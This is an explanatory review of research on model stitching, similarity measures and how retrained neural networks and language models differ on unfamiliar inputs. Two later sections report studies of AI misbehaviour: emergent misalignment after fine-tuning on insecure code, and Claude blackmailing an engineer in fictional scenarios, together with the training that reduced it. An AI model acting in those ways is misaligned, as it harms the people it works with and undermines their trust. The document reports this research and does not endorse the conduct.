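Similarity scores compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. They don't show whether one network could use the other's arrangement, or whether either network's answers depend on the part they share. Researchers can test both more directly by feeding one network's representation into another to see whether the combination works, or by removing part of a representation to see whether the answers change. A difference that the readout ignores will lower a similarity score but won't affect these tests, while a small difference that the readout relies on may barely change the score but make a test fail.

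### How stitching works

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver):

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer at which to cut each network.
3. Insert a small adapter between the two parts. It is usually linear, turning the sender's vector z into Wz + b.
4. Train W and b on the receiver's task, changing nothing else.
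5. Measure the stitched network's error on new examples and subtract the receiver's own error. The result is the stitching penalty.

A penalty near zero means the receiver can use the sender's representation. The adapter has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the technique. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier that mislabelled 43 per cent of test photographs from ImageNet. One sender had also learned from ImageNet, and another from Places, a collection of scenes. The stitched networks had these error rates on ImageNet photographs:

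| Convolutional layers taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 54% |
| All five | 50% | 65% |

Without a trained adapter, the error was above 99 per cent, so the networks could not use each other's vectors directly. A linear map made the early layers almost interchangeable, but later layers depended more on what the sending network had learned to do.

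*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found closer agreement between image classifiers of the same design. Networks trained from different seeds could be stitched at every layer, with the error rising by at most about 3 percentage points. The early layers of networks that had learned their representations without labels could also be stitched to the later layers of a network trained with labels, which raised the error by up to 5 points. In one such pair, centered kernel alignment (CKA) ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching never raised the error by more than 3 points. Stitching in a representation learned from 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

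Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender to check that the adapter was not performing the task by itself. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. Insulla and colleagues suggest using the same comparison to measure how much the adapter learns by itself. However, these early experiments all tested the stitched networks on images from the same source as the adapter's training images, so they did not cover unfamiliar inputs.

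### Successful stitches between networks that use different cues

For instance, suppose that in the two-feature example the sender stores only x1, the receiver stores only x2, and the receiver's readout returns the stored number. Since x1 = x2 in the training data, an adapter that multiplies by 1 gives a penalty of zero. But on the input (1, −1), the stitched network returns 1 and the receiver returns −1.

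Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built an image version of this problem in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so either cue gave the right label. One network had learned to use only the digit and another only the colour. When they stitched the colour network into the digit network, the combination did better than the digit network alone at every layer they tried. Yet the two original networks would give different answers for a 6 on the colour that normally goes with 7.

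Other stitches worked even though the sender had no relevant information. Plain patches of colour, stitched into a network trained on grey digits, gave 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for that network on its own task. An ImageNet classifier stitched into the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted photographs into ten classes with 88 per cent accuracy, while the birdsong classifier's own accuracy on birdsong was 78 per cent. Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random vectors, clustered around one random centre per class. When these were stitched into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy reached 100 per cent.

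The likely explanation is that the adapter only needs well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points if the centres are linearly independent, as random vectors with thousands of entries almost always are. The adapter can therefore move each cluster to where the receiver represents some class. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise that blurred the clusters, which fits this explanation. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Model Stitching* that late layers of small image networks could be stitched into much earlier layers of others. They suspected that adapters were finding new representations that happened to work.

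The birdsong and random-vector tests go beyond normal stitching because they train the adapter to pair unrelated classes. The first coloured-digit test uses normal stitching, and it alone shows that a successful stitch can join networks that rely on different cues. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a good adapter.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test, which uses inputs that the sender cannot tell apart:

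1. Take a training image, and start a second image from random noise.
2. Adjust the second image until the sender's representation of it is almost the same as its representation of the first.
3. Train the adapter so that the stitched network responds to the second image as the receiver does on its own.
4. Measure how closely the stitched network and the receiver agree on ordinary test images.

In the two-feature example, the first input might be (2, 2) and the second (2, −5) or (2, 3). The sender stores 2 every time, while the receiver's own answers are −5 and 3. The adapter can at best return an average, so the stitched network will do badly even on ordinary inputs, which reveals a difference that normal stitching misses.

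The stricter test also worked in a similar case with real images. The receiver was trained on ordinary photographs, and the sender on photographs in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. Normal stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers, but agreement fell to chance under the stricter test. Agreement also fell faster with depth when networks trained from different seeds were stitched together than when a network was stitched to itself, so even retrained copies seem to ignore somewhat different things.

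This is one of the few stitching methods that use inputs unlike the training data, though only to train the adapter. These inputs start as noise and may have little in common with the unusual cases people care about. In the pixel experiment, testing the networks on photographs without the pixel would also have revealed the problem, because those that relied on it did little better than chance. The stricter method is more useful when nobody knows which cue to remove. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and acknowledge that no true measure of functional similarity exists to check their results against.

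### Reading one language model's states with another's output layer

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted a linear map from one language model's final internal states to another's, then used the second model's output layer to generate each word. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70 correctly and Llama 3 8B alone answered 58. Passing Qwen's mapped states through Llama's output layer gave 68 correct answers, and passing Llama's through Qwen's gave 48.

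Accuracy therefore mostly followed the model that supplied the states. This suggests that the two readouts are fairly similar once a linear map aligns them, and that much of the difference in ability arises before the readout. If this also holds for unfamiliar inputs, such models would disagree mainly because they represent those inputs differently, and less because they read out the representations differently.

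The swap was less successful for open-ended writing. Combinations that worked well scored about 60 to 70 per cent as high on quality as single models, and combinations whose sender had fewer than 4 billion parameters did poorly. Writing also tended to be better when the models split text into the same tokens. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the share of matching tokens correlated with writing quality at 0.90, so some of the compatibility may come from developers' shared choices about vocabulary.

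Gorbett and Jana also tried layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and got no correct answers. They conclude that the models share an output space rather than a way of reasoning. But as described, the test sends the mapped states straight to the receiving model's output layer, which normally receives only the last layer's states. A model's own middle states might fail the same test, so these results are weak evidence about whether the middle layers match.

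A further experiment changed the kind of text used to fit the map. It used text-embedding models and a fixed classifier trained on the receiving model's vectors. The results below are for Qwen vectors mapped into the space of an OpenAI model:

| Task | Chance | OpenAI vectors | Qwen vectors, map fitted on the task's texts | Qwen vectors, map fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
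| Types of question | 17% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% |
| News topics | 25% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 7% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% |

The map fitted on other texts still did far better than chance, so it captured something general about the two models. But it was wrong far more often, on about 42 per cent of the questions and a third of the encyclopaedia entries. These texts were new to the map but probably not to the models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary English. Even so, a map that worked almost perfectly on one kind of text did not fully carry over to another, as it would need to for any limit on how differently the models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

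### Translation without paired examples

Stitching gives the adapter matched examples or labels, so it can force unrelated clusters together. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two models' vectors without matched examples or labels. It trains on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages.

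A translator network converts vectors from either model into a common form, then into the other model's form. Training aims to make the translations indistinguishable from real vectors to a second network trained to spot them, to recover the original when a vector is translated there and back, and to preserve the inner products between vectors. When the researchers left out single parts of the method, the translator never found the right match. The translator can rely only on regularities already present in how both models arrange their vectors, so its success is better evidence of shared geometry than a successful stitch.

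To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the nearest real vector in the target space belonged to the same text. Three of their five main models were built on BERT, an older language model, and pairs of these were often compatible without any translation. The other 14 combinations are more informative:

| Test texts | Number of candidates | Median share matched correctly | Range |
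|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, as in training | 8,192 | 98% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 96% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 12.5% | 1–60% |

Unlike most stitching experiments, this one tested inputs that were unfamiliar, at least to the translator. Jha and colleagues describe the translator as robust to inputs that are sometimes very far from its training data. The tweet results support this, although matching was easier with only 800 candidates. The medical results are far above chance (about 0.01 per cent), but most of the precision was lost.

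For one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 84 per cent on Wikipedia to 1 per cent on medical records, while the average cosine similarity between translations and their targets hardly changed (0.83 and 0.82). The translations of medical records were still close to their targets, but rarely close enough to identify the right record. This may be partly because medical records resemble one another, which would make matching harder for any translator.

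Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a later method, uses linear transformations instead. Neither method tests whether models behave alike, because embedding models only produce vectors, which other systems then use to make decisions.

### Matching neurons and features

Linear adapters can mix all the entries of a vector, so they can't be used to tell whether individual neurons match. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem predicts matching neurons only in networks with little spare capacity, and large language models usually have more. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds by correlating the activity of every pair of neurons across copies over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently had a counterpart that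 was active on the same inputs. The copies could still share a larger fraction of their information, since each could spread the same information over its neurons in a different way.

The directions that sparse autoencoders find also depend on the seed, even though the method looks for meaningful directions instead of relying on single neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared.

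The language model was identical each time, so the mismatch came entirely from the autoencoders. If two different models appear to share few features, the cause may therefore be the autoencoders rather than the models. Both studies used ordinary text and looked for correspondences without swapping anything between models, so they do not show how much mismatched neurons or features affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

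### Sixteen language models on reasoning problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used similarity scores and an intervention to test whether language models that represent problems similarly also reason similarly. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 800 problems, drawn equally from standard tests of mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Most of the results concern the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

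At each layer, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. They treated the first layer where the probe beat chance as the point of decision. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but differ in how they produce answers.

The large gap does not establish that the models reason differently. All the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the models had written anything. The decision point is where correctness becomes predictable, which may not be where a model settles on an answer. CKA also falls when one network stretches some directions more than another does, even if a linear map could undo the difference. Gorbett and Jana's swaps worked best at the last layers, where Usama and Chang report divergence. The two results are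 compatible if the models store similar information there at different scales. Usama and Chang cite Bansal and colleagues as evidence that stitching fails in late layers, but in those experiments stitching worked at every layer for networks of the same design.

#### Removing information about correctness

The intervention began with a probe trained on one model and tested on another. The probe was 66 per cent accurate at predicting whether the second model would be right, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The models therefore shared only a little usable information about correctness.

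Usama and Chang then removed the direction (or few directions) that the probe relied on. For a single direction u of length 1, this replaces the activation vector x with x − (x·u)u, leaving everything at right angles to u unchanged. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 per cent of predictions changed, or about one answer out of at most 70. On problems that at least 10 models had solved, 5.5 per cent of predictions changed, averaged over eight models.

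The researchers infer that the shared information about correctness has little effect on answers. They may be right, but a direction that predicts whether a model will be correct need not affect which answer it gives. For example, a model might represent how difficult a question looks. A probe could use this to predict errors, even if removing it left the answer unchanged. The same information might also remain in other directions after this one is removed. The experiment shows that the models didn't depend much on one weak signal, but leaves open whether they depended on the rest of what they shared.

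#### Hard problems and untrained networks

The models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). The trend reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The difference for common sense was only 0.007, so the trend was clear in only two of the four subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics reversed the trend because few methods work in arithmetic, so models that succeed tend to use the same method. They proposed this after seeing the results and acknowledge that it needs an independent test.

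Untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang take this to mean that training makes models less alike and that much of their similarity comes from architecture. However, ordinary CKA is inflated when representations are wide relative to the number of inputs, and they did not calibrate the scores against chance. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, has 3,584 entries per vector. Unrelated random vectors of that width would have a CKA of about 0.82 on 800 problems and 0.95 on the 201 hard ones. Trained networks effectively use fewer directions, so their chance scores should be lower, perhaps by different amounts at different layers. Part of the fall from 0.875 to 0.274 could therefore come from reduced inflation.

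Width cannot be the whole explanation, because untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), and width does not inflate that measure. One possible reason is that untrained networks mostly pass on surface features, such as which words a prompt contains, so they group similar prompts together. Training would then replace some of this agreement with distinctions that differ between models. Whatever the reason, a high score between trained models does not by itself show that training made them similar.

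Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. Average CKA is 0.917 in deep layers in one analysis but 0.274 after the decision point in another. The neighbour scores for hard and easy problems are also the same to three decimal places with five neighbours as with ten, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906), which may be the most relevant result for the argument from convergence. Differences in the number of problems could also have affected these scores. Still, models whose representations were very similar by this measure often answered differently, even though all the problems came from standard tests and none were chosen to be unlike the training data.

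## Retraining the same model and testing it on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the models compared so far differed in design, size or training data as well as in their random choices, so it is hard to tell what made them disagree. Researchers can isolate the effect of the random choices by retraining one model with a new seed and keeping everything else fixed. They check that the copies do equally well on familiar inputs, then compare them on unfamiliar ones. This should be an easy test for the argument from convergence to pass, because the copies share their data and design. If they still behave differently, we have less reason to expect models from different developers to behave alike.

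### Image classifiers and early language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier. Fine-tuning trains an already trained (pretrained) network further on a narrower task, so these copies shared most of their training. For unfamiliar inputs, the researchers used ObjectNet, whose photographs show everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

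| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Disagreement between copies, ImageNet (same classes as ObjectNet) | Disagreement between copies, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 25.9% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 52.0% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Most of these differences did not show up in average accuracy. Among the copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, yet two copies typically gave different labels to about half the photographs. Disagreement should rise somewhat on a harder test, because two copies can disagree only when at least one is wrong. The copies were also far from independent. A typical pair gave the same label to 49 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, although each copy was right on only 26 per cent, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 23 per cent.

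On other unfamiliar images, accuracy itself depended on the seed. When the researchers heavily pixelated the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies of ResNet-50 was 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 on the originals.

D'Amour and colleagues found differences in social bias too. They pretrained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models performed about equally well, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. A model's score on the main task barely predicted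 how strong this correlation was.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer. On familiar sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time.

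The unfamiliar test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50. A score of zero suggests that a copy consistently followed a rule, roughly that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. Even the best copy was only modestly better than guessing, so the copies differed mainly in how strongly they followed this shortcut, and none had reliably learned the grammar. Most of the variation was in one of the test's six main categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five.

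The shared pretrained representation therefore did not determine how the copies behaved on unfamiliar sentences. But that representation changed during fine-tuning, which updated BERT's own weights as well as the new output layer.

These models are now mostly of historical interest, and current systems easily handle sentences this simple. Later studies found that average scores usually vary little between seeds, but individual answers and behaviour on harder unfamiliar tasks can still vary a lot.

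### What differed inside the copies

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the difference inside McCoy and colleagues' models. They compared the ten copies that did best in the variable category with the ten that did worst. They stitched copies together without a trained adapter, which is possible because copies fine-tuned from the same network still represent inputs in much the same coordinates.

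On familiar sentences, joining two copies within the first three-quarters of the layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. In the last quarter, joining a copy from the best group to one from the worst group reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two copies from the same group still barely reduced it. CKA also separated the groups only in the late layers. One sentence in the paper reports higher CKA between the groups than within them, but the appendix describes the groups as diverging, and distances calculated from the scores put them in two separate clusters. On the unfamiliar sentences, the researchers used only stitching, which again separated the groups in the final layers.

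This is encouraging for similarity measures, because they detected a difference between networks on familiar inputs that did not show up in their accuracy. In the two-feature example, the measures could not detect a difference on familiar inputs if one network stored only x1 and the other only x2, because the features always coincide in training. In real data, two cues rarely coincide perfectly, so networks that use different cues may represent even familiar inputs somewhat differently.

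However, Brown and colleagues chose the two most extreme groups already knowing how each copy had scored on the unfamiliar test, and did not try to sort the copies by similarity alone. The result also shows that a high similarity score can be misleading, since copies with nearly interchangeable early and middle layers still behaved very differently on simple sentences.

### Language models retrained from the beginning

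Fine-tuned copies share the same pretrained network, so they can't show how much pretraining depends on the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to give ten copies of each size.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was stable. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two copies choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

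Shi and colleagues found that copies of Pythia-410M still shared neighbours even in large collections of captions. Models can therefore arrange ordinary text similarly and still answer questions quite differently. But models this small get many of the questions wrong, and minor differences between them may determine their answers when they are close to guessing. More capable models could agree more often just because more of their answers are right.

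Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured agreement on the probabilities of the next token instead, using five copies of each size. They calculated the average KL divergence between copies on text from the same source as the training data. It did not fall steadily during training:

1. Untrained copies gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they began fairly similar.
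2. Between steps 16 and 256, the copies became much more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context.
4. After that, they slowly became more similar again.

The copies' predictions of the training data improved throughout, even while they diverged from one another for a time. In the last stage, copies of larger models converged again faster, while copies of the smallest model ended about as far apart as they had begun. This supports the idea that larger models converge more, at least on familiar text. The trend may be stronger than it looks, because the five copies of the largest model included one of van der Wal and colleagues' outliers.

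However, the copies converged unevenly. They agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. Rare tokens are still familiar inputs in the sense used here, but this pattern is what one would expect if agreement depended on how much training data covers a case. Average KL divergence can hide such disagreements because common tokens dominate it. A low value also doesn't guarantee similar representations, as Nielsen and colleagues proved.

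### Copying a representation or copying behaviour

The most informative recent experiment tests whether differences in representation between seeds cause differences in behaviour. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified cities only by number and never gave their coordinates, so a model had to learn the map from the statements. The runs differed only in their seed, and their final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another.

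The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The unfamiliar test examples mixed cities from both groups. Half the models scored at least 0.89 on new examples of the familiar kind, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The researchers counted 216 of the 278 models as failing to generalise.

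Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar inputs was enough to identify the models that did well on unfamiliar inputs. Models with lower loss did somewhat better on average, but the 27 with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 best. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in borderline models. Initial weights from models that did well gave no reliable advantage when combined with a different data order.

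Yang and Park intervened to find the cause. They chose one of the best models as a teacher and tried two ways of improving two poor ones before fine-tuning:

| What the poor models copied | Accuracy on mixed examples |
|---|---|
| The teacher's predictions on ordinary pretraining text | 0.07 |
| The teacher's internal representation of the same text | 0.27 and 0.28 |

Copying the teacher's predictions made the models more similar to it on familiar text (in one model, the KL divergence fell from 0.10 to 0.02), but did not help them with mixed examples. Copying the teacher's representation did help, and the researchers kept training the models to match it during fine-tuning. As a control, they instead held the poor models close to their own earlier representations, which had no benefit. They then repeated the copying with 274 different teachers. Teachers that generalised better tended to produce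 better copies (a correlation of 0.70).

In a separate version of the experiment, the researchers gave the network each city's true coordinates directly. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 0.17 with shuffled coordinates, which also gave each city a consistent label but the wrong position.

These results support one premise of the argument from convergence, that what a network represents influences its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks that are made to share a representation behave more alike. But the results count against the premise that separately trained networks converge, because even networks with the same data and design and nearly the same loss did not reliably arrive at the same useful representation. Yang and Park also could not identify which property of a representation matters. Simple geometric summaries barely predicted how well a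 model would generalise. A linear probe predicted this better, but the tenth of models it ranked highest still left out 8 of the 15 best.

A world of numbered cities is much simpler than human language, so Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with Pythia language models. They fine-tuned copies on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across copies with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 across copies with 410 million. The larger models did better but varied more. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the outlier runs may have widened the larger models' range. Among the smaller models, giving the weakest one a strong model's representation near the output raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Doing the same in early layers helped no more than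 holding the model close to its own representation.

### Fine-tuning seeds in larger models

Few studies retrain large models several times because even fine-tuning them is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Many results on random seeds therefore come from older models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. On one set of yes–no questions, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points, but two copies disagreed on about 5 per cent of the questions.

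On a two-choice test of cause and effect, pairs of copies agreed only 68 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Accuracy also had a standard deviation of almost 13 points, so some copies had learned the task badly. That is a problem of unreliable training rather than underspecification, which concerns models that fit equally well. The study used only familiar inputs, so it gives only a baseline for how much copies disagree when the kind of input doesn't change.

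Seed effects also make it harder to interpret experiments that train each model only once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the resulting models on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions. Scores varied about twice as much between runs as expected from the choice of questions alone, which has a usual margin of 3.4 points. A difference of a few points between two training methods may therefore reflect only the seed.

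The largest models with a seed comparison on unfamiliar inputs come from research on emergent misalignment. This is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned open models with two seeds each and compared the effects of secure and insecure code. Positive numbers mean that the model trained on insecure code behaved worse:

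| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |

The paper classes the effect as inconsistent in three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, because it was statistically significant with only one of the two seeds. This does not by itself show that the seeds differ, since a result can fall just short of significance by chance. The pretrained model mattered more than the seed. Across the 11 models with reported results, the two seeds differed by about 0.6 on average, while the models' averages over both seeds ranged from about −1.0 to 3.7. Comparing fine-tuning seeds may therefore understate how much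 independently pretrained models differ, though these models also had different designs and training data.

### When the test becomes familiar

Developers can also produce models with equally good test scores by changing the training data instead of the seed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude acts in fictional scenarios where it can pursue its goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22 per cent of cases.

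The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a dataset almost three times as large lowered it to about 1 per cent. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a broader range of situations.

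In another dataset, which was less like the test, users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them advice. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the model trained on the advice data did better on the audits. The test score therefore could not identify the better model. Once developers train on cases like those in a test, the test no longer measures behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

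This experiment compares training sets that differ in content, and it shows that developers can influence behaviour on unfamiliar inputs through their choice of data. Unlike a seed study, it doesn't show how much chance matters. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just the right answers. When they left out the step in which Claude revised the example responses to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate on the original test was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

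### Predictable amounts of disagreement

Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can also follow regular patterns. On many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets, models that are more accurate on one are also more accurate on the other, and the relationship is close to a straight line after a standard rescaling of the percentages. Agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line, a pattern known as agreement-on-the-line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) writes the relationship as

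Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar score) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar score) + b,

where the score is either one model's accuracy or two models' rate of agreement. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers, so researchers can estimate a and b from unlabelled data and use them to predict accuracy. Suppose a = 0.9 and b = −0.5. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate on familiar inputs, and agree on 92 per cent of them, should be about 74 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar inputs and agree on about 78 per cent.

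This regularity concerns how much models disagree, so it doesn't imply that they behave alike. The method works only if their agreement falls along with their accuracy. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model met this condition reliably only when their output layers started from different random weights. When only the order or selection of the training data differed, the copies agreed too much on unfamiliar inputs, which made the method's predictions worse. On corrupted photographs, for example, the average relative error was 37 per cent when only the data order varied and 15 per cent when the initial weights did.

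Some of these experiments closely resemble the two-feature example. The researchers froze an image model's representation and trained only a linear readout, so every copy had the same representation of every image, familiar or not. Different initial readouts still led to extra disagreement on unfamiliar images, while different data orders led to much less. In the two-feature example, too, training preserves the initial difference between the weights, and the data order doesn't matter.

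The straight-line relationship also has exceptions. It did not hold for accuracy or agreement on Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals. It also could not have predicted McCoy and colleagues' results. Their models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, so it would have given them nearly the same predicted accuracy on the swapped sentences, where their actual accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The method did work for models trained on the same familiar data and tested on another general collection of sentence pairs, so it seems better suited to broad changes in the source of the data than to tests aimed at a particular shortcut.

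### Default answers far from the training data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' outputs tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For example, if 70 per cent of the training images show healthy skin and 30 per cent show disease, that prediction is a 70 per cent probability of healthy skin. The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text, with several kinds of network and training objective.

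Under the proposed mechanism, training tunes each layer to respond to the directions along which familiar representations vary. Unfamiliar inputs produce representations that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. What remains comes mostly from the network's biases, constants it adds regardless of the input. In the networks the researchers examined, these biases together produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

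If this held generally, retrained copies would become more alike far from the training data, because the best constant prediction depends on the training answers, not the seed. Developers could also choose a safe default. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess would average −3.5, so declining is the best choice without seeing the input.

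This tendency has known exceptions, such as images altered deliberately to fool a network. It also describes average outputs, so two copies can both move towards the constant and still choose different labels. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers often chose different labels on ObjectNet. The shared default also need not be humanlike, since people can often confidently recognise an object in a strange setting.

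Networks can also extrapolate in a quite different way. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that a ReLU network's outputs eventually change linearly as an input moves away from the data, so they can grow without limit. In the paper's own example, groups of networks were confidently wrong about distant inputs. Both patterns can occur because inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. Doubling every entry of an input exactly doubles the output of a ReLU network without biases. Rotating an image or adding noise to it instead changes the direction of the input vector, which can weaken the network's response.

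Language models may also have defaults, though these are probably more complicated than a constant. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on what its pretraining text implies an AI would do. In one version of a test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Models from different developers could share such a default, since they are trained on many of the same stories. But it would reflect how people have written about AI, which may be very different from how people would act in the same situation.

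## Shared training data and shared mistakes

Separately trained models may agree because the data leave only one good solution, but their agreement is strong evidence of this only if the models are independent. Language models are not fully independent, because they learn from much the same web text, most of them have similar architectures, and some learn partly from text that other models wrote.

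Current models may still be alike, whatever the cause. But this objection gives us less reason to infer that models trained on different data would also be alike, or that whatever the models agree on is correct.

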